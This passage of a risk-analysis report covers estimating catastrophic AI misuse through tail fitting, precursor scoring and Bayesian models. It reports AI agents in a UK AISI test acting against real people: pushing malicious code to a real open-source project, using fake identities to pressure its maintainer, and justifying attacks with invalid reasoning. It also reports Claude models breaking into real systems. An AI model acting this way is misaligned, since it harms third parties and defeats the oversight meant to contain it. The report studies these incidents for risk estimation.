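The lowest threshold gives the worst forecast and the smallest standard error. Most of the 909 losses are small, and in this example loss frequency falls more slowly with size among small losses than among large ones, so the estimated tail is much too heavy. A $100 million threshold removes the bias but leaves ten losses, so the 95% interval for the index runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. Real records often miss small events, which flattens the slope further at low thresholds.

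Fitting the full generalized Pareto distribution would remove the bias here, because the invented losses follow it exactly. But estimating two parameters instead of one makes the index less certain. With 100 losses and a true index of 1, the 95% interval for the index widens from about 0.8–1.2 to about 0.7–1.6.

### How the error grows with distance

Suppose an analyst has a year of records with 100 losses above $10 million, and the Hill estimate is 1.0. The standard error is 0.1, so the 95% interval is 1.0 ± 0.2. The number of losses a year above x is then

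N(x) = 100 × (x / $10 million)^(−α)

| Loss above | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.5 a year | 1 a year | 0.4 a year |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 a year | 0.001 a year | 0.0001 a year |

The highest estimated frequency is about six times the lowest at $1 billion and 100 times the lowest at $1 trillion, where estimates range from one event a century to one every 10,000 years. These ranges reflect only sampling error, not uncertainty about whether the tail is Pareto.

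More data would narrow the hundredfold range only slowly. Reducing it to a tenfold range would take 400 losses, or four years of records if conditions stayed the same. The largest of 100 such losses would typically be about $1.4 billion, so the trillion-dollar estimate is for events about 700 times larger than anything in the data.

### Terrorist attacks as large as 9/11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were statistical outliers. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used, so it would not influence the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500.

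They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, with replacement, fitted a tail model to it, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as New York's. They repeated this 10,000 times for each model and averaged the results.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen anew each time | 35% | 18–67% |
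| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The power law is a Pareto tail with an index of 1.4. (Clauset and Woodard give the exponent as 2.4 because they define it for the probability density.) Under this model, each deadly attack has a 0.0027% chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 deadly attacks, the expected number of that size is 0.36, which corresponds to a 30% chance of at least one.

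Statistical tests could not distinguish between the three types of tail, even with data on about a thousand attacks that killed ten or more people, yet the estimate varies threefold depending on which type is used. It also depends on the threshold above which the tail is fitted. In 15% of the samples, this threshold fell to 4 or 5 deaths, which produced heavier tails and raised the upper end of the interval from 41% to 67%.

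Clauset and Woodard also fitted the international attacks separately. These made up only 12% of the data but had a heavier tail, with an index of 0.93. The fit gave a 48% chance that they would include an attack as large as the one in New York. A subset of attacks can't be more likely to include such an event than the full set, so the 48% and the 30% for all attacks can't both be right, although their intervals overlap. Analysts who pool different kinds of AI misuse could get the same contradiction.

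For 2012 to 2021, the forecast depended mostly on the number of deadly attacks per year. The three models gave a 4–12% chance of another attack on that scale if there were 400 a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. The yearly number was hard to predict from past data because it had already risen about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006. The share of attacks that killed ten or more people stayed near 8%.

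The journal published several responses. Introducing them in *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) notes that discussants questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on simulated data for which the true probability was known. The method's 90% intervals contained that probability close to 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the method tended to choose too low a threshold and therefore estimate too heavy a tail.

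### Predicting crashes from near-crashes

Road safety researchers measure how close vehicles come to colliding, fit an extreme value distribution to the closest encounters, and extend it to the point of contact. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that the underlying process has to be smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. Researchers can test these extrapolations against police crash counts, because crashes are rare at any one junction but common enough to count over a few years.

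For *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, an early study for the state of Indiana, Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed junctions with traffic lights for eight hours each. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, reaching it. Their crash estimates had a "promising relationship" with recorded crashes but varied widely. Simulations suggested that a few weeks of filming would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) uses data on 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of freeway. The peaks-over-threshold method performed better than an older method that uses only the most extreme value in each block of time, but the crash estimates still had large variances.

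In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated traffic instead of filming it. They ran five one-hour simulations of each of five junctions in Leeds, England, and recorded how many seconds each pair of vehicles was from colliding at their closest. They compared the extrapolated crash rates with police records for 2021–2023.

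The predictions fell within the 95% interval around the police count at all five junctions when the simulated drivers were trained on real traffic, but the method failed at all five when the drivers followed simple programmed rules. The near-crashes have to come from realistic driver behaviour, even when the traffic volumes match.

All five predictions passed, but the test was lenient. A junction with one recorded crash a year had an interval from 0.2 to 2.9, so a prediction could be nearly three times the recorded rate and still pass. The result also depended on how Liu and colleagues combined the runs. At one such junction, averaging five separate fits gave a prediction of 1.79 crashes a year, while a single fit to all five runs gave 0.01. Only three of the five junctions passed with the single fits.

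That instability comes from the fitted parameters. At the same junction, the curve for the combined runs had a negative shape parameter, −0.28, which gave it an upper limit only 0.03 seconds past the point of collision. Changing the shape to −0.25 would make the estimated crash probability almost 300 times higher, and changing it to −0.29 would reduce it to zero.

Near-crash data are well suited to extrapolation because a collision is a fixed point only about a second and a half beyond the threshold, and the same drivers cause both crashes and near-crashes. A trillion-dollar AI disaster is much further from the available data and may involve different people from those behind the recorded incidents.

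### Cyber losses

Studies of cyber losses disagree about the shape of the tail. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found a power law with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost in each data breach. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a log-normal distribution described the sizes of breaches in a public list of American incidents. A log-normal tail can look like a power law over the range of the data, but it eventually falls faster than a power law, and its average is finite.

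Both studies count stolen records, which convert poorly to dollars. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) instead uses financial losses from a database of companies' operational losses. It uses peaks over threshold to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones and models each group with its own distribution. If that division is right, a curve fitted to everyday losses would misjudge the extreme ones. Like other loss databases, this one tends to leave out small incidents.

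### Forecasts of rare model behaviour

AI developers might test a model on a thousand requests before releasing it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict the worst response in a large deployment from the results of a small test.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model nearly always refuses may still have a tiny chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance p and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

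Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst request in 100 has a 2 in a billion chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 5 in a million chance. Their scores are about −3 and −2.5, so the score rises by 0.5 with a tenfold increase in requests. Two more tenfold increases would raise it to −1.5, so the worst request in 100,000 should have about a 1% chance of a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a log-normal model fitted to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability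 that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts also worked well in a smaller experiment with freely written answers.

Later work found larger errors on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots and forecast the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their worst-case forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, extrapolating from 250 messages to 2,050 gave a forecast about 60 times too low.

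A likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated their requests in a uniform way, while real users write many kinds of message. Suppose one message in 100 million is of a kind that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. A test of a million messages has a 99% chance of containing none, but ten billion messages from users would contain about 100. If common messages carry little information about the rare kind, as Schwarzer and Niekum note, no forecasting method that uses only common messages can predict the rare kind.

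They solved this by retraining the model until its worst responses followed the line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The method doesn't carry over to real-world misuse, because analysts can't retrain the attackers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting them. It used these measurements to predict the worst-case risk on new requests accurately, but there were only about twice as many new requests as tested ones.

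All these forecasts concern what a model writes, not harm in the world, which also depends on who is asking and what they can do with the answer. They measure severity by the probability of an output, not in deaths or dollars. Researchers can check a forecast by generating another 90,000 requests, but they can't generate real attacks to check a forecast of harm. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same source, though they acknowledged that real adversaries may adapt.

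### Theory and data on AI harm

Perrier models the tail of AI harm theoretically. Some property of an AI system or its use, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, fluctuates at random. The loss is zero while this property stays below a critical value, but above that value the system jumps to a new state and the loss can become very large. Perrier argues that the chance of a huge loss depends on the chance of crossing the critical value, and that the losses can follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

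The paper fits no data, and its result depends on how the unmeasured property varies. If that property follows a normal distribution and the loss grows as a power of the distance past the critical value, the tail of the loss distribution falls faster than any Pareto tail. The main theorem also combines two incompatible cases. It assumes that the largest losses occur just past the critical value, but its power-law formula puts them far beyond it.

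In the model, tail fitting would be useless if losses were zero until the jump, because there would be no small losses to extrapolate from. An analyst would instead have to measure the property itself and estimate how close it was to the critical value.

None of these AI papers fits a tail to actual losses from AI misuse, and the public records would support only a crude fit. The FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 average about $40,000 each, but distributions with very different tails can have the same average. Fitting a tail requires a list of individual losses, especially the largest, with a consistent rule for what counts as one event. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, but its severity levels are too broad to give a reliable tail index.

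### Infinite averages and upper limits

A Pareto tail with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean. The average of the recorded losses then keeps rising as more are recorded, because sooner or later a new loss is larger than most of the earlier ones combined.

Real losses can't be infinite, so an analyst who needs an average has to choose an upper limit. The table shows the expected yearly cost, in billions of dollars, of the 100 invented losses above $10 million. Any loss above the limit counts as equal to the limit.

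| Tail index | Limit of $1 billion | Limit of $1 trillion | Limit of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 46 | 122 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

All three indices fit the data. With an index of 1.2, raising the limit above $1 trillion hardly changes the expected cost, but with 0.8, raising it from $1 trillion to $100 trillion (roughly the world's annual economic output) nearly triples the expected cost. We can't determine the limit from the records.

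The tail may also steepen well below any physical limit. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* finds a tail index of about 1 for catastrophes since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the population. If that index held at lower severities, catastrophes that killed at least 0.1% would have been ten times as frequent as those that killed at least 1%, but they were only about four times as frequent. An analyst who extended the shallower slope between 0.1% and 1% to a 10% death rate would predict 2.5 times as many catastrophes of at least that severity as an index of 1 implies.

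The estimated chance of human extinction through war can vary greatly with how much of the data is used to fit the tail. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits Pareto tails to estimates of the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. The annual probability of extinction is near 1 in 8,000 when the tail is fitted to about half of the years, but about 1 in 110 billion when it is fitted only to the 32 worst years.

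The essay favours the lower figure, since deaths can't exceed the population and the most extreme years should be the best guide to the far tail. However, the 32 years are not independent observations, because the worst ones fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. Those years rank highest only because of a correction for missing records, based on a historian's rough guess that the sources capture less than a tenth of conflict deaths from that period. Without the correction, the worst years would be those of the two world wars.

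### Dragon kings and changes beyond the data

A "dragon king" is an event too large to fit the curve that describes the other events, because a different mechanism produced it. The largest nuclear accidents may be examples. In AI misuse, a dragon king could come from a second group of actors, or from a failure that spreads through many systems at once.

Dragon kings are hard to recognise in heavy-tailed data. In a Pareto tail with index α, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^(−α). The New York attack killed about 5.5 times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the database. With an index of 1.4, a ratio at least that large has a 9% chance, so it isn't strong evidence of a separate mechanism. The ratio would have to exceed 8.5 for the chance to fall below 5%. With an index of 1 it would have to exceed 20, and with an index of 0.7 it would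 have to exceed 72.

This test works only after the extreme event has happened, because the earlier data contain no warning of it. Suppose two curves agree exactly up to $1 billion and give the same total chance of a larger loss, but above $1 billion one falls steeply and the other stays flat up to $1 trillion. Any set of losses below $1 billion is equally probable under both curves, so no statistical test or quantile plot of those losses can favour one, however many losses there are.

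Schwarzer and Niekum prove that test requests and real requests to an AI system can have distributions of risk that are almost identical by standard measures, yet have worst cases that differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. An analyst therefore needs a reason from outside the data to believe the mechanism stays the same, such as evidence that the same gangs could carry out the larger attacks by the same methods.

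### The case for extrapolating anyway

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters that haven't happened, and any budget implies some view of how likely those disasters are. Treating the probability as zero because no such event is on record is also an extrapolation, and it assumes an extremely thin tail. Clauset and Woodard point to financial models that assumed thin tails and so gave almost no probability to widespread defaults on risky American mortgages.

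A stated calculation lets critics find the weak step, which they can't do when an official just calls a disaster "very unlikely". They can dispute the threshold, replace the Pareto tail with a log-normal one, or argue that attackers have changed since the records began. Cui and colleagues were wary of the terrorism estimate, but they argued that the advantage of statistical modelling is often in making every assumption explicit rather than in giving precise answers.

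People often repeat a number without its assumptions, and "0.001 a year" sounds more certain than "very unlikely". Clauset and Woodard reported each tail model separately, because averaging them can hide the disagreement and produce intervals that are too narrow. For the invented cyber losses, an analyst could report 0.4 to 2.5 events a year above $1 billion if the tail is Pareto, and give the log-normal estimate beside it. At $1 trillion, it would be more honest to publish only the hundredfold range and say that it doesn't account for any change of mechanism.

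## Estimating how close each AI incident came to catastrophe

The precursor method includes attacks that were stopped before they caused any losses, which fitting a curve to past losses leaves out. It adds up the conditional probability of catastrophe for each attack. Nuclear engineers who use this method have test data on pumps and well-studied accident sequences, but analysts of AI incidents have to work out most of the sequence from scratch.

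### Scoring one incident

Suppose criminals use an AI model to write malicious code and slip it into the next update of an accounting program that thousands of companies use. An engineer notices the code the night before release.

As in the reactor studies, the analyst treats whatever had already happened as certain and lists only the barriers between the infected update and a $1 billion loss. The engineer might have missed the code (20%). The customers' security software might then have failed to catch it (25%), and the damage might have spread too far for backups to keep the loss below $1 billion (20%). Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion loss.

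A barrier that held once may still be weak, so each percentage needs evidence. The software company could plant 50 harmless flaws in its own updates and count how many get past its engineers. If 10 do, the estimated chance of a flaw getting through is 20%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 34%. The percentage for the last step is mostly judgment, because very few attacks have caused close to $1 billion in damage.

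### AND-gates and OR-gates

Engineers call this kind of sequence an AND-gate, because every barrier has to fail:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

As before, each p is conditional on the earlier failures. Using each barrier's average failure rate instead can give a very different answer. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three barriers 90% of the time, while the other half pass each barrier 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50% at every barrier, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But most of the attackers who reach the second barrier are skilled, so 82% of them pass it, and 89% of those who remain pass the third. The probability of passing all three is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

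In an OR-gate, any one of several routes is enough:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the criminals could also have reached the accounting program's customers through a contractor's remote login or another supplier's component, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the three routes works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 35%, which raises the incident's score from 1% to 1.8%. An analyst who treats this step as a single barrier counts only the route the criminals tried, and so understates the risk. With two such steps in the chain, the score would be about three times too low.

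The OR-gate formula assumes that the routes fail independently. If one alert security team watches all three, the true chance could be as low as 20%, the figure for the most likely single route. It can't be higher than 40%, the sum of the three routes' chances.

Anterola and colleagues use OR-gates for two stages of a biological attack, obtaining the agent and releasing it, because an attacker could do either in more than one way. They point out that assigning each stage a single small probability gives only a lower bound on the chance of success. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about how interchangeable the routes are.

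### Adding up the scores

The table shows three invented incidents from one year, including the accounting update.

| Incident | What stopped it | Chance of catastrophe | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written malware reaches a payroll company | Security software | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Intruders using AI agents steal a password at a power company | A second login check | 0.001 | 9% |
| Malicious code enters an accounting program's update | An engineer's review | 0.01 | 90% |
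| Total | | 0.0111 | 100% |

The total implies one catastrophe every 90 years, and almost all of it comes from the accounting update. If the right score for that incident were 0.1, the estimate would be one catastrophe every 10 years, and if it were 0.001, one every 480 years. Making the payroll company's score ten times higher would raise the total by only 8%.

The accounting incident's score could easily be off by a factor of ten. It is the product of three percentages, and if each were too low by a factor of 2.2, the score would be about ten times too low. Two teams of nuclear experts, who had far better data, produced estimates for the Browns Ferry fire that differed by a factor of more than 100. It makes sense to have a second team independently score the worst incident before anyone refines the scores of less serious ones.

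### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The nearest published work on AI models whole attacks instead of scoring real incidents. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of cyberattacks, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. Each model multiplies four quantities:

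annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The method has six steps. The researchers choose a set of scenarios, build a model of each, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose a measure of AI capability, ask experts how AI at a given level would change each quantity, and combine the answers by simulation. They used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability, as the capability measure.

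Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the scenarios in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts so the estimates would cover all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

AI at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

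The experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but it is still encouraging for precursor analysis, which takes the number of events from records and needs experts mainly for probabilities. The simulated experts are a less promising source because they gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans did, with narrower uncertainty, and the gap in total risk grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

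These models resemble the 1975 Reactor Safety Study more than the precursor programme that followed it, because they start before anything has gone wrong. An analyst can still use their step probabilities to score a real incident. Anterola and colleagues give the following probabilities for the steps of an intrusion into a company's network, taken from a SaferAI ransomware model. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

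| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Moving through the network | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Getting the data out | 85% |
| Causing damage or getting paid | 80% |

The product is 8.4%. If defenders remove the intruders just after they gain higher privileges, the first three steps have already happened, so each counts as 1, and the other four multiply to 40%.

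That is the chance that the attack would have succeeded, which is much higher than the chance of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues put the average damage from this kind of attack at $4 million. If one in 10,000 successful attacks caused more than $1 billion in damage (a rate invented for illustration), the incident's score would be 0.00004.

Even the 8.4% is in doubt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues treat 60% and 8.4% as two estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap unresolved. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 starts at 26%, well above 8.4%. The estimates may differ partly because the 8.4% comes from a model of ransomware, while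 the simulation tested the takeover of a whole network.

### Why cyber estimates can be checked and biological ones can't

Anterola and colleagues estimated $67.9 billion a year in added cyber harm by summing the harm from ten kinds of attack. They used the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies. For phishing, they assumed that AI adds 16 million attempts a year and that 12% of them succeed, each causing $10,000 in harm, for a total of $19.2 billion.

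They call the 73% share from low-skill, high-volume attacks a modelling choice, not a finding, because they chose inputs that made harm without AI match Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion estimate for global cybercrime. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel out all the added low-skill attacks, about $18 billion in added harm would remain.

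The same inputs imply a frequency for catastrophes. Only two of the ten kinds of attack have an average cost above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion per success, and attacks on a national scale, at $10 billion. AI adds 0.0024 successes a year to the first and 0.00024 to the second, or about one every 380 years in total. Together they account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion, so the headline figure contains almost no information about catastrophic attacks.

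The inputs for those two rows also look wrong. They imply that about seven attacks a year would succeed without AI and cost billions of dollars each. Yet NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, is still one of the costliest cyberattacks on record.

Analysts can spot this mistake because cyberattacks leave records. They can check estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success against breach reports, counts of software flaws and tests on simulated networks. Anterola and colleagues conclude that none of these three quantities is observable for sophisticated biological attacks. The number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has seen a complete attack succeed, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. They therefore give no estimate of expected biological harm.

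A few cruder attacks are on record, such as the 28 biological cases in Binder's data, but the failures of unskilled attackers are poor evidence of how often a skilled team would succeed.

Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap, because they mostly measure knowledge and planning. If an attack requires every step to succeed (an AND-gate), perfect help with a step that attackers already pass half the time can only double the overall chance of success. Raising the success rate of another step from 1% to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten. Anterola and colleagues think that hands-on and physical work is now the main obstacle, though they warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are eroding it. Yet none of the standard tests measures the release stage.

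Anthropic ran the closest thing to a test of the whole process, a series of trials comparing protocols that experts wrote with and without its models. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be noise.

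The score for a biological precursor incident would therefore rest on expert judgment. Structured surveys can show where experts disagree, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, left internet access open, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

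In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. AISI (2026) confirmed in a follow-up that the agents caused no real-world harm.

Nobody intended harm, so this incident counts as an accident rather than misuse under the earlier inclusion rules. It is still a candidate precursor because the definition of catastrophe used here also covers incidents that an AI directs.

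| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Review by the project's maintainer | Held: the maintainer refused the code |
| Caution by a member of the public | Held: the person opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment |
| General security monitoring at AISI | Worked late: it raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
| Live monitoring of the test | Absent |
| Limits on internet access | Absent by choice |
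| Developers' cyber filters | Off by choice |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | Untested: no agent tried to break out |

One refusal in one attempt is little evidence of how likely the maintainer was to approve the code, since it is compatible with an approval rate anywhere from zero to 95%. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as "narrow" in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant.

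The later steps are even less certain. The loss would have depended on how many organisations installed the code, how soon someone noticed it, and what it did on their machines. The agent was trying to solve its challenge, not to cause damage, so the code might have done little harm even if it had spread widely.

Suppose the chance of approval was between 5% and 50%, the chance of wide spread between 1% and 20%, and the chance that the damage then passed $1 billion between 0.1% and 5%. These invented ranges give a score between 5 in 10 million and 5 in 1,000. By nuclear regulators' cut-offs, the lowest score is too small to count as a precursor and the highest is "significant".

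The model's own restraint should also get a high chance of failure if it is counted as a barrier. Counting it assumes that the model would have stopped if it had known that the people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

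The 10 runs out of 122 can't be treated as a general rate for such incidents. AISI chose to run the agents without filters, so an analyst scoring this incident counts the filters as having failed. To forecast how often such incidents will happen elsewhere, the analyst needs to know how often capable agents run with open internet access and no filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution.

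The 10 runs are also not 10 separate precursors, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) provides a rare exposure count for similar events. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three of the cases. After finding the fourth, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

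The incident rate depends on which total is used as the denominator. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller set is more relevant because a model with no internet access can't break into an outside system. Even that rate may not apply elsewhere, since all four cases came from tests built by the same partner company.

### Harms that nobody has imagined

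Carpenter and colleagues aim to counter the Lucretius problem, the habit of judging future risks only by past ones. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and they propose a permanent programme to shrink the last group. Writers would produce detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the chance and cost of each. The programme would publish the results and then start on new scenarios.

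The United States already does something similar for terrorism. A federal insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened.

Their case is strongest for disasters that have no smaller versions in the records. Suppose a scenario has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion. An analyst who leaves it out underestimates the expected annual loss by $200 million, and more data on past incidents won't reduce the error. The AISI test shows how quickly the records can go out of date. AISI had never seen an agent direct social engineering at real people, so a list of its incidents up to June 2026 would have contained nothing like it.

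Keeping the writers and underwriters separate also protects against panic. A writer's job is to make a disaster vivid, but the underwriters can still judge it nearly impossible.

The method's weakness is that it relies on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues assume this in their mathematical model and acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on a loss that hasn't happened. If the true chance in the example were 1 in 10,000, the scenario's expected cost would be $2 million a year, and including it at $200 million would be a far larger error than leaving it out.

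Precursors can provide part of the missing check. Suppose the underwriters estimate that a scenario would cause 0.01 catastrophes a year, and that one in 1,000 attacks that reach a certain early stage would end in catastrophe. About 10 attacks a year should then reach that stage. If a thorough search of three years of records finds none of the expected 30, then the scenario is less likely than the underwriters thought, its later barriers are weaker than they thought, or attackers are reaching that stage unnoticed.

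Precursor analysis can also reveal a new kind of attack before it causes a disaster, as the AISI test did. It can't help with catastrophes whose early stages leave no trace. Scenario writers may think of some of these, but Carpenter and colleagues accept that they will miss others. They also warn that writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories, and that malicious actors could learn from the scenarios.

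An analyst can combine the two methods in one estimate by listing precursors and scenarios separately and counting each risk once. Before July 2026, the analyst would have listed an AI agent's attack on an open-source project as a scenario. That risk now has a precursor, so also including the full scenario estimate in the total would count it twice.

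## Combining severity levels in a Bayesian hierarchical model

Scoring incidents one at a time requires a detailed account of each, but most records of AI misuse give little more than a rough severity. Analysts can still use rough records by sorting incidents into levels and estimating the share at each level that goes on to the next. If a level is nearly empty, the estimate depends on a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believed before seeing the counts. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the counts to give an updated distribution, called the posterior.

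### A chain of shares

Incidents arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, as in the Poisson model behind the frequency-severity curve. A share q₁ of them reach the serious level, a share q₂ of the serious ones become severe, and a share q₃ of the severe ones become catastrophic:

catastrophes per year = λ × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

The usual prior for a share is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and it carries about as much weight as a + b observed incidents. If n incidents reach a level and s of them go on to the next, the updated mean is

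(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Suppose 10,000 incidents happen in a year. Of these, 100 are at least serious, 1 is severe and none is catastrophic. The table gives the estimated shares under two priors.

| Share | Count | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor to serious | 100 of 10,000 | 1.005% | 1.000% | 1.005 |
| Serious to severe | 1 of 100 | 1.49% | 1.00% | 1.5 |
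| Severe to catastrophic | 0 of 1 | 25% | 0.9% | 27.5 |

The counts give a precise estimate of the first share, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. The second share is much less certain, with an interval from about 0.1% to 4.6% under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. For the third share, the same prior gives an interval from 0.04% to 85%, so the single severe incident provides almost no information about it.

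If the analyst uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for every share, the estimate is 0.37 catastrophes a year, or one every 2.7 years. With the same records, switching to Beta(0.1, 9.9) for the last share alone lowers the estimate to 0.014 a year, or one every 74 years.

Beta(0.5, 0.5) has a mean of 50%, although statisticians often call it non-informative, and hardly anyone believes that half of all severe incidents turn into catastrophes. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%, which matches the observed shares at the two lower levels. If each level is 100 times as harmful as the one below, a constant share of 1% corresponds to a Pareto tail with an index of 1. Choosing this prior therefore means extrapolating the slope from the lower levels and giving that extrapolation the weight of ten observed incidents.

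Data on additional severe incidents would close the gap only partly if none of them became catastrophes. After 100 such incidents, the first prior would still give a share 5.4 times as high as the second. As more such incidents accumulated, the ratio would approach 5, the ratio of the two values of a (0.5 and 0.1), but never fall below it. A single catastrophe among the 100 would reduce the ratio to 1.5.

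### Partial pooling

So far the model treats all misuse as one group. Estimating fraud, cyber and biological misuse separately would leave almost no data for the last of them, while merging them would assume that all three have the same shares. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each group has its own share, and the analyst assumes that these shares come from a common distribution:

group's share ~ Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

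Here μ is the average share across groups and κ measures how alike the groups are. When κ is large, the groups' shares lie close together. If n incidents in a group reach a level and s go further, the group's estimate is

(κμ + s) / (κ + n)

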